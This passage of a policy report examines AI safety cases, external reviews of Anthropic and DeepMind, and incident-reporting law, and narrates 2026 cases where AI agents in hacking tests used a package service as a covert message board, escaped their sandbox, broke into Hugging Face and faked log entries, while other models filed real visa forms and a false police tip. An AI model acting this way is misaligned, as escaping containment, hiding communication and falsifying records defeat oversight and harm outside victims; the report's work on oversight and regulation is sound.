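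DeepMind's argument that Gemini is unable to scheme would not need a history of design decisions if the tests were conclusive, but they are not. The reviewers also point out that DeepMind has commercial reasons to improve the abilities its safety case relies on Gemini lacking, since planning and awareness of context make a model more useful. A safety case that tracked development could explain when those improvements would invalidate it.

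The charge of "paper safety" fits less well. DeepMind listed ten reasons to doubt its own document and published its tests for others to use, which people who write only to reassure others seldom do. It also examined some real hazards, including sabotage of code and of safety research, though informally. The published documents do not establish whether anyone at DeepMind would have acted on a bad result.

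### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic cooperated with each of METR's reviews by sharing internal documents and answering questions in a joint chat channel. METR agreed each time that the risk was very low, but it objected to parts of Anthropic's reasoning.

METR's first review was its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to take harmful actions on their own that would contribute to a later catastrophe. METR received the report's full text, including passages Anthropic planned to redact, and asked the company to confirm a checklist of assumptions.

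One of those assumptions concerned the model's written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of bad intent. If a developer penalises a model for suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to hide it. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible training pressure of this kind on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Over the whole review, METR's list of problems fell from 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 significant and 9 minor.

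METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR asked more than two dozen questions and had two major disagreements with Anthropic. It thought that the model might recognise when its behaviour was being tested, and that Anthropic had too little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful aims from such tests.

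Anthropic revised the report within three weeks of sharing it. METR then withdrew two significant and six minor objections, but not its objections about the model recognising tests. METR said in its announcement of 12 March 2026 that it expected Anthropic to make similar changes to the public version.

METR's harshest criticism is in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate scientific research to a dangerous degree. Its main evidence was a survey asking 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none thought so. But three had initially said it was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five, but not with the employees whose answers were reassuring.

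METR found further problems when it saw the questionnaire. The most reassuring answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at one in a thousand. Anthropic also told employees in the introduction that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level. METR learned, too, that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. On 8 May 2026, METR announced both its original review and an updated one, which it wrote on the assumption that Anthropic would correct this in the public report.

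METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate, but it still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on people having used the model for months without anyone credibly reporting that it had automated a dangerous field of research. That is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but it was not available when Anthropic decided whether to release the model. A reviewer with only the report before release would have had much less reason to agree.

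These reviews' independence was also limited because Anthropic could veto publication of either 2026 review, a power that METR wants to remove in future. Anthropic did not use the veto and obtained only one change, to the wording of a minor point. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide.

Such reviews still depend on someone asking for them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 Risk Report but had not, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

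### Scores for published frameworks

Many more companies have published safety frameworks than safety cases, so frameworks are easier to compare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore came from missing measures that at least one competitor had already adopted.

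Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on plans to look for unknown risks. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Some companies weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification.

Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They did not measure compliance with SB 53 or the EU Code, so a low score does not mean that a company has broken the law. The scores also involve judgement, and they measure companies' written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do.

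The finding about vague language matters most for enforcement. Stelling and colleagues report that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps, including a pause in development. Such wording commits them to very little. Because SB 53 holds large developers to their own frameworks, those with precise commitments face more legal risk than those with vague ones.

Frameworks have become fuller since then, but the problem remains. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published or updated frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It said the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. California could still ask for more. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues treated the level of detail in frameworks as an open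 question of implementation.

Documents on individual models have similar gaps, and *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found the largest in safety-critical subjects such as cyber risk and resistance to jailbreaks. It also counted 947 different section names across the documents, including 97 for information about how to use a model. A regulator comparing companies would first have to find where each had put the relevant facts. Reports on internal use may vary even more, since *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave developers "significant discretion" over their contents.

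### Disputes over missing safeguards and late reports

The first prominent allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

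OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently for long periods. OpenAI had stated this interpretation in the safety report it published with the model. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement.

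The critics answered that the framework was not ambiguous, and that if it was, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Anyone can read the framework and judge its wording, but an investigator would need OpenAI's tests or access to the model to judge whether it had long-range autonomy, and California's Office of Emergency Services cannot demand either.

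The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* alleges that Anthropic's own framework required it to discuss the risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview within 30 days of certain internal uses, and that it did not. Another forum user, joanv, quotes Anthropic's system card as saying that staff could use an early version from 24 February 2026. Anthropic published its new framework and its February Risk Report on the same day, and joanv asks whether that report should have covered Mythos.

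Anthropic published a risk document on Mythos Preview, so the disagreement is about timing and which kinds of use trigger the deadline. The author also argues that giving a few outside customers early access may have counted as public deployment, which would have made a discussion due immediately. This remains an allegation about a company policy, and it would matter under SB 53 only if the same commitment appeared in the framework that Anthropic publishes under that law.

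### What public documents reveal, and what takes access

The table sorts the main faults and open questions by what an outsider needs to resolve them.

| Fault or question | What it takes to find out |
|---|---|
| DeepMind's main claim was broader than its argument | Reading the safety case |
| Nine of its eleven situational awareness tests were much alike | Reading the descriptions of the tests |
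| Five of Anthropic's 16 employees first gave less reassuring answers | Reading the system card alongside the risk report |
| The survey's wording favoured reassuring answers | Seeing the questionnaire |
| One employee never directly answered the key question | Asking Anthropic about its follow-up |
| Training pressure on Claude's reasoning may not have been negligible | Asking for details, and a further search by Anthropic |
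| Opus 4.6 appeared to cheat on tasks more often than Opus 4.5 | Running the models |
| Whether Gemini failed its tests on purpose | Experiments on the model, and possibly its training records |
| Whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy | OpenAI's test results or access to the model |

Careful readers can find faults of reasoning in a public document, often quickly. Reviewers of DeepMind's safety case noted many of its problems on their first reading, and those with more experience of AI and safety engineering spotted more. A regulator with a few such experienced reviewers could therefore send back a weak argument without special access.

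Errors of fact are harder to find, because an inaccurate statement can fit into an otherwise sound argument. METR reported that the redacted passages in the Opus 4.6 report had little influence on its conclusions, so removing the redactions would not have solved this problem. It learned more by asking about things that Anthropic had left out. Anthropic told METR privately that one set of experiments, on whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed, had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors elsewhere in the report.

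Reviewers with access can also find out that a criticism is mistaken. METR had suggested checking whether Opus 4.6 reasoned openly about cheating on impossible tasks, and dropped the point when Anthropic replied that the model generally did. A reader with only the public report could have kept raising an objection that Anthropic had an answer to.

Even with this much access, METR had to take a good deal on trust. It saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees in the survey, and in the 2025 review it could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models. For that review it also wanted to check for misrepresentation by interviewing employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to its checklist, but it managed to interview only one.

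## What makes an incident report useful, and how the 2026 break-ins tested the reporting laws

An incident report can expose a mistake that reviewers of a safety case missed, but only if the company notices the incident, reports it and keeps enough evidence to explain it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to work through a task on their own) escaped from tests at several companies and broke into other organisations' systems. California officials said SB 53 did not require a report on the best-known case.

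### How aviation divides the work

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington in bad weather descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided hitting the mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

American aviation has since divided the work among three bodies. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send confidential reports of mistakes and close calls to NASA, which cannot punish anyone and removes names before it shares the lessons. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and can demand evidence. It does not assign legal blame, and federal law keeps its conclusions about causes out of lawsuits for damages. The Federal Aviation Administration enforces the rules. Except in cases involving a crime or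 an accident, it may not use a NASA report to penalise the person who sent it, and it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if that person reported it within ten days.

AI has no equivalent division. Dixon and Frase's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) found no concerted federal effort even to compile AI incidents. The European Commission now receives incident reports, investigates them and fines companies. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports but cannot investigate them.

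### Five choices and what each one costs

Lawmakers first have to decide whether to require reports only after an incident has caused harm. A harm threshold keeps the number of reports small and makes the duty fairly clear, but the authority then learns of a hazard only after it has hurt someone. Wei and Heim cite hospital studies in which fewer than 1% of safety events caused serious injury and 82% caused none. AI incidents may not follow the same proportions, but if they are similar, requiring reports only for serious injuries would leave most of the evidence unreported.

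Near misses are harder to define. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes definitions that three US federal agencies offered in voluntary guidance in October 2026. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. These definitions cover far more than the state laws do, but they still leave companies much room to decide which actions are "significant".

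A second choice is whether reporting rules should cover models in training and testing. Companies test models partly to provoke bad behaviour, and a developer measuring hacking skill should not have to report every successful hack. But testers often switch off safeguards and give models powerful tools, so a test can be more dangerous than ordinary use. Whether the model stayed inside the test may be a better criterion for reporting than whether the company has released it.

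It is hard for an incident report to be both fast and complete, because other possible victims need a warning within hours, while finding the cause can take weeks. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, the company's first notice could report only access to some internal datasets and credentials. Eleven days later, the company published a reconstruction with a detailed timeline. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach explains that early statements need careful reading because "no unauthorized package shipped" does not mean that the intruder lacked the access to alter one. Reporting rules can avoid most of the conflict between speed and completeness by asking for a short notice first and a full account later. The EU Code asks for both, but the state laws make the later account optional.

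Confidentiality lets a company describe a weakness before fixing it, but other developers with the same weakness may never hear of it. Even the California legislators and governor who receive incident reports may see them with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). Removing names, as NASA does, would work less well for AI because there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one filed the report.

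The remaining choice is whether to protect candid reporters or collect evidence for penalties. Hoefer points out that a good report records what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, the same facts a prosecutor or plaintiff wants to establish. California's officials may pass a report on to other agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), so a developer's lawyers have reason to keep it short.

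### What a useful report contains

A report from which others can learn has to include:

- a timeline that separates the start of the incident, its discovery and the first warning to those affected;
- the model and version, the tools it could use and the safeguards that were running;
- the logs that the company has preserved, and any gaps in them;
- how the incident came to light, and which alarms should have sounded but did not;
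- the cause, or the competing explanations and the evidence that would decide between them;
- the safeguard that failed, and why;
- the repair, the person responsible for it, and a date for checking that it worked.

Suppose Larkfield has to report the hospital break-in, in which a hobbyist connected its model Heron to free hacking tools. A poor report might read:

> On 14 March, Larkfield learned that a third party had misused one of its models together with external software. No patients came to harm. Larkfield acted quickly, strengthened its safeguards and remains committed to the highest standards of safety.

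A good one could still fit on a page:

> On 12 March at 21:10, a user with a free account connected Heron 1.2 to a public set of hacking tools and entered a hospital's network. Hospital staff saw the intrusion, cut the connection at 23:40 and told us on 14 March. Our monitor had raised no alert because it reads messages one at a time, and the user had split the attack into small steps that each looked harmless. We have kept the user's 212 messages, Heron's replies and its commands, except for six minutes that our logging system dropped. We do not yet know whether the user was a beginner. If they were, our safety case is wrong about what Heron lets a beginner do. We closed the account on 14 March, found two more with the same pattern and warned the organisations they had targeted. From 28 March, the monitor will read whole conversations. Our head of security will repeat the attack against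 it and send you the result by 4 April. Other developers whose monitors read single messages should check for the same weakness.

Both versions are accurate. The poor one has a date and a plain description, and would come close to meeting California's minimum if it also explained why the incident qualified, but nobody could act on it. After reading the good version, another developer could test its own monitor that afternoon, and an official could ask on 5 April why no result had arrived. A cautious lawyer would want to delete the admissions about the missing six minutes and the possible error in the safety case, but a regulator would learn more from those two sentences than from the rest of the page.

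### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. In the test, an agent has to exploit a flaw in software and retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI ran the models without the safeguards it uses in its products and confined each agent to a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The agents could still reach an internal service that supplied software packages.

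Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from this group. The agents used the package service as a message board, then exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. None of this improved their scores. Many agents had already worked out their flags but wrongly concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them.

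OpenAI had received several warnings:

- In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same board. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
- On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the package service. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed hacking tests on 7 July.

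The leaders handling the July response did not understand that agents were communicating or why that mattered. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The discovery of 5 July is a good test of near-miss reporting because it was serious and came six days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Even if California had required a report, its 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. If New York's 72-hour limit had been in force, it would have expired on 8 July. Writing down how the agents had gained control might have forced OpenAI's responders to explain the message board before they restarted. But a report would not have stopped the agents by itself, and no state official had the power to halt the test.

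Hugging Face, the victim, detected and stopped the intrusion and was the first to make it public. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI agent system was responsible but did not name the agents' owner. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a security alert about agents inside OpenAI's own systems started an investigation. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and published its first notice on 21 July.

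This sequence depended partly on luck. Hugging Face had good monitoring, and the agents later attacked OpenAI itself in a way that set off an alarm. A smaller company might not have noticed the intrusion, or might never have learned where it came from.

### What METR's investigation could establish

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at the company over three visits. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

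OpenAI says one of the agents' primary motives was to find solutions online, but METR concluded that they seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal answers. Hiding the answers more securely would not have removed that motive.

More access made METR's report more accurate than a two-day investigation would have. On its first two visits, METR worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts from a broader search, and METR substantially revised its account.

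METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, whether similar incidents had happened before, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether OpenAI's response and repairs were adequate. METR's report therefore gives an independent account of the agents' behaviour, but readers must rely on OpenAI for most of what they know about the failed safeguards and the repairs.

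The evidence had gaps. The agents had studied ways to falsify their records, and METR found small faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained access that could have let them edit it. METR thought significant tampering unlikely but could not rule it out. The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions, and METR could not question the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

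No human team could have read all this material in six days, so METR delegated much of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. METR saw no specific lies but was not confident it would have caught any.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the scope and terms of the work. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. It also acknowledged that fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators had influenced its judgement calls while editing. Even an honest investigator will face this pressure if it depends on invitations.

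### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Nobody had died or been injured, so the clause on loss of control did not apply.

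The clause on deception requires no injury, so it is less obvious whether that clause applied. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets SB 53 as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only evaluations meant to provoke the deception in question, and OpenAI had designed ExploitGym to measure hacking, not to test whether agents would falsify their own records. A prosecutor could argue that the exclusion did not apply, but would also have to show that the deception revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. LawAI, a legal research institute, called it "far from clear" whether the breach would trigger the California, New York or Illinois law.

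Even if the officials' interpretation is correct, the result is odd. Agents escaped a developer's control, did what would probably be a crime if a person did it, and stopped partly because the victim shut them out. Regulators running a new reporting system most need to learn from events like these. OpenAI itself has since argued that California's rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

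### What the EU was told

In late July, a European Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before these became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and asked for more information.

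The European rules covered this incident better than California's did. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover real-world testing, and MLex (2026) reports a dispute over how the rules apply when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test. The model that drove the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale, also took part, and its involvement probably strengthens the case that OpenAI had to report the incident.

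Two other OpenAI incidents show how uncertain the duty is. In the spring of 2026, its agents took over a disused German wiki and exchanged messages there for two months, in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission, but a spokesperson would not disclose when, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because the Act requires reports "without undue delay". The spokesperson said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must describe planned measures precisely.

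OpenAI filed no formal report on the other incident, "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's September article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its models broke into real systems during hacking tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company says it told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It judged that the models recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and it found no attempt at concealment.

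To the victims, these incidents looked like the one at Hugging Face, but OpenAI's agents had broken through a barrier, whereas Anthropic had left its barrier open. Anthropic could prevent much of the danger by checking its configuration before each test, but that check would not have stopped OpenAI's agents. A report that recorded only "unauthorised access during testing" would have left out this difference.

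In October, Anthropic disclosed further incidents outside hacking tests. Hoefer describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and in May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October.

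In the Philadelphia case, most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed anything. Legal deadlines start only when the company notices an incident, so a company with poor monitoring can take two months to notice one and still report it on time. A useful report therefore gives the dates of both the event and its discovery, and a regulator should ask about the interval between them.

Anthropic disclosed a wider range of incidents than a reporting law would have produced, since none of those described here involved a death or injury. The disclosures were also voluntary, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it disclosed everything it found or how many incidents it has yet to find.

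### Proposals for better reporting

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, victims, government testers and the companies' own announcements. The brief makes seven recommendations. The right-hand column shows how each applies to the events of 2026.

| GovAI's recommendation | What happened without it |
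|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | California did not require OpenAI to report the compromise that it found on 5 July |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | An internal prototype under evaluation drove the attack, and lawyers disagree about whether EU law covers such models |
| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | METR needed OpenAI's invitation and investigated only the questions they had agreed |
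| Make it easier to trace an agent to its source | Hugging Face announced the attack without naming whose agents were responsible |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | METR's transcripts had missing parts and no times for individual actions |
| Test "safe harbors" that protect early, candid reporters | A company that publishes its mistakes gives evidence to anyone who sues it |
| Require a repair plan, check it and share the lessons | OpenAI published a plan, but METR's investigation did not cover whether it was adequate |

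The recommendations on investigation and data preservation address a weakness in all three state laws. In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, published by Lawfare, LaRoche (2026) points out that none of them specifies what investigation must follow a report or what evidence companies must keep. Larkfield could send California a short, truthful statement and delete Heron's logs a month later, unless a lawsuit or another law required it to keep them. Nobody could then find out how the hobbyist had evaded the monitor.

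This seems the easiest gap to close. The law can require companies to keep logs without requiring officials to read them, and investigators could still consult them later. But logs of customers' conversations contain private information, so the law would need to limit how long companies keep them and who may see them. The agents whose actions are logged must also be unable to alter or delete the logs. The October federal guidance recommends tamper-resistant logs, an analysis of the root cause and stronger controls before a system resumes work, but companies don't have to follow it.

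Independent investigation would take far more resources. METR's six-day investigation covered only part of one incident, even with unusually generous help from the company. An investigator with legal powers could choose its own questions without worrying about whether the company would invite it back, but it would still need people who could make sense of thousands of very long transcripts.

### Overload, legal exposure and under-reporting

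A broad duty to report near misses could produce more reports than an authority can study. AI models often cheat on tests, and OpenAI reviewed millions of test and training runs after the break-in. Suppose, for illustration, that a company did five million runs a year and one in a thousand involved a minor breach of the rules. It would have to report 5,000 near misses a year, and a small state office could study only a small fraction of them.

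Tiered reporting would reduce the load. A company could log every breach and send the authority regular totals, but report individually any breach in which an agent left its sandbox, stole credentials or tampered with records. Independent investigators would examine only the worst cases, as GovAI proposes. Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to report the compromise of 5 July individually. NASA handles roughly 100,000 aviation reports a year in a similar way. Its analysts screen them all and follow up on those that suggest a hazard.

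Legal exposure is harder to deal with. Kolt and colleagues proposed protecting developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. The Commission has done much less, stating only that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. A regulator can still use the facts in the report to build a case.

Aviation's best-known protection is an imperfect model for an AI safe harbour because it covers individual pilots and mechanics, who have little power, while an AI safe harbour would protect some of the world's richest companies. A closer comparison is a programme in which the Federal Aviation Administration forgoes penalties against an airline that discloses its own accidental violation before the agency learns of it, and then fixes the problem. On similar terms, OpenAI could have earned protection by promptly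 reporting what it found on 5 July. It would have had none for the attack on Hugging Face, which harmed another company and was already public. Limits like these would encourage early warnings without letting a developer escape responsibility just by reporting.

A safe harbour does not help with incidents that the developer has not noticed. OpenAI's monitoring missed the German wiki, and Anthropic took about two months to detect the false police tip. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) adds that developers often cannot observe what happens to models that anyone can download and run. It recommends collecting reports from the whole chain of companies that deploy a model, and making reports easier to file. It also argues that New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

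Publicity sometimes produces candid reports more effectively than law does. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, describes how agents that the company Trajectory Labs was testing probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, and impersonated its staff. Both organisations published frank accounts, though no regulator required them to. Neely thinks each was candid because it knew the other would publish. The same pressure existed after Hugging Face announced its breach, but it depends on a victim who notices and is willing to speak. OpenAI faced no such pressure over its discoveries in June and early July, because no outsider knew about them.

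Nobody can yet measure how many incidents go unreported. No authority has published a count of the incident reports it has received. California's first summary is due in 2027, and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. The Commission has confirmed individual filings but given no total. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A low figure in California's first summary would not show whether companies are complying, because the definition of a reportable incident is so narrow that a company could comply fully and have nothing to report.

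## What a regulator needs in order to judge the reports it receives

Even if California had defined an incident less narrowly and OpenAI had filed a full report on the Hugging Face break-in, someone at the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) would still have had to understand the report, spend weeks on it, obtain the logs and get the tests stopped. To do this, a regulator needs expertise, staff time, access to models and records, and the power to demand changes or halt an activity. It also needs independence from the company and from anyone in government who wants the company to succeed.

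### How one gap defeats the rest

Suppose Larkfield sends an authority its model report on Heron, which states that beginners using the model failed in all 60 attempts to break into a practice network. The authority has many staff, the full logs and the power to delay the release, but nobody there has ever tested an AI model. The staff count 60 attempts and 60 failures and find the report accurate. They don't know to use the logs to check whether the attempts were ten tries at each of six exercises, which would make the result far weaker evidence.

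Suppose the authority hires one expert, who has forty other reports to read. The expert spends two days on Heron's report and never reaches the appendix that describes the exercises.

With more time but no access, the expert finds the appendix and asks Larkfield how hard its testers tried, but Larkfield may lawfully decline to answer. METR's reviews of Anthropic showed how important such questions are.

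If the expert has access but the authority has no power, the expert may write to warn Larkfield after getting Heron to break into the practice network, but Larkfield can still release the model on schedule. Power also affects the earlier stages, because a company is likely to answer questions faster when they come from someone who can delay its launch.

Finally, suppose the authority has everything it needs except independence. The minister in charge has just announced that Larkfield will build a large data centre in the country, and the expert's finding stays in draft. This failure is the hardest for outsiders to detect, because a regulator that suppresses a finding looks the same as one that found nothing.

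The parts can replace each other to some extent. Legal power can secure access, and good access saves the time reviewers would otherwise spend reconstructing missing material, as the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had to do. But no part can make up for the complete absence of another, so adding staff to an authority with no right to ask questions may achieve very little.

Expertise probably takes a regulator the longest to build. Haddon-Cave listed "the triumph of generalists over specialists" among the causes of the Nimrod disaster. He also warned organisations that outsource work to remain an "intelligent customer", one that knows enough to judge what it is buying. A regulator that pays outside evaluators to test models needs the same knowledge, and it has to recruit from a small pool of people whom AI developers also want. After *Trust but Verify*, the report by Ziosi and colleagues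 on California's law, one of its writers joined Cal OES, another joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group joined OpenAI.

### How many reviewers the work takes

Suppose eight developers each file six model reports a year, and a careful review of each report takes 400 hours. Reviewing them all takes 8 × 6 × 400, or 19,200 hours a year. If a full-time reviewer has about 1,600 hours a year for this work, the regulator needs 12 reviewers.

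The 400 hours are an assumption. The closest documented figure for an AI safety argument comes from the external review of DeepMind's safety case, which took roughly four person-months. In a 1,600-hour working year, that is about 533 hours, so the authority would need 16 reviewers. A regulator might work faster because it could demand the missing documents. But the reviewers examined only one hazard, scheming, and ran no tests on the model. A report that also covers cyberattacks and biological weapons would take longer.

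Oil refinery inspections suggest a higher figure. The US Chemical Safety Board reported that a comprehensive federal inspection of a refinery took about 1,000 inspector-hours. The table shows how many full-time reviewers a regulator would need for eight developers under different assumptions.

| Hours per review | 3 reports per developer a year | 6 reports | 12 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (a quick reading) | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
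| 400 (the starting assumption) | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 533 (the DeepMind review) | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| 1,000 (a refinery inspection) | 15 | 30 | 60 |

These averages don't show the busiest periods. If all eight developers released a model in the same month, the authority would have 3,200 hours of work to do. Each reviewer has about 133 hours available a month, so it would need 24 reviewers to finish within the month. With 12, the work would take two months, and where companies don't have to wait for approval, the public would already be using the models.

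Besides reviewers, an authority needs lawyers, managers, incident investigators and people to keep its files secure. AI tools may cut the hours per review, as they did when METR used agents to read transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, but someone has to check the tools' work. AI that speeds up reviewing may also speed up the release of new models.

Reviewers would cost little by the industry's standards. California's governor proposed $618,000 a year for two posts to handle reports under SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). At $309,000 per post, 12 reviewers would cost about $3.7 million a year and 16 about $4.9 million. Eight developers that just met the law's revenue threshold would have combined revenue of $4 billion. Finding suitable people is the harder problem, and the $309,000 has to cover more than salary.

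### The North Sea before and after Piper Alpha

The best-known comparison between a weak regulator and a strong one comes from offshore oil. On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea restarted a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded, starting fires that destroyed the platform. The disaster killed 167 people.

A government inspector visited Piper Alpha in June 1988, the month before the disaster, partly to follow up a fatal accident that had exposed weaknesses in the platform's system for handing over maintenance work. The inspector found nothing seriously wrong, but the system failed again on the night of the disaster. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, judged the inspections so superficial that they were of little use as a test of safety. He found that there were too few inspectors and that their training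 and guidance were inadequate.

These inspectors worked for the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for developing Britain's oil and gas. They mostly enforced detailed rules, and a platform could comply without anyone considering how a fire in one part would spread to the next.

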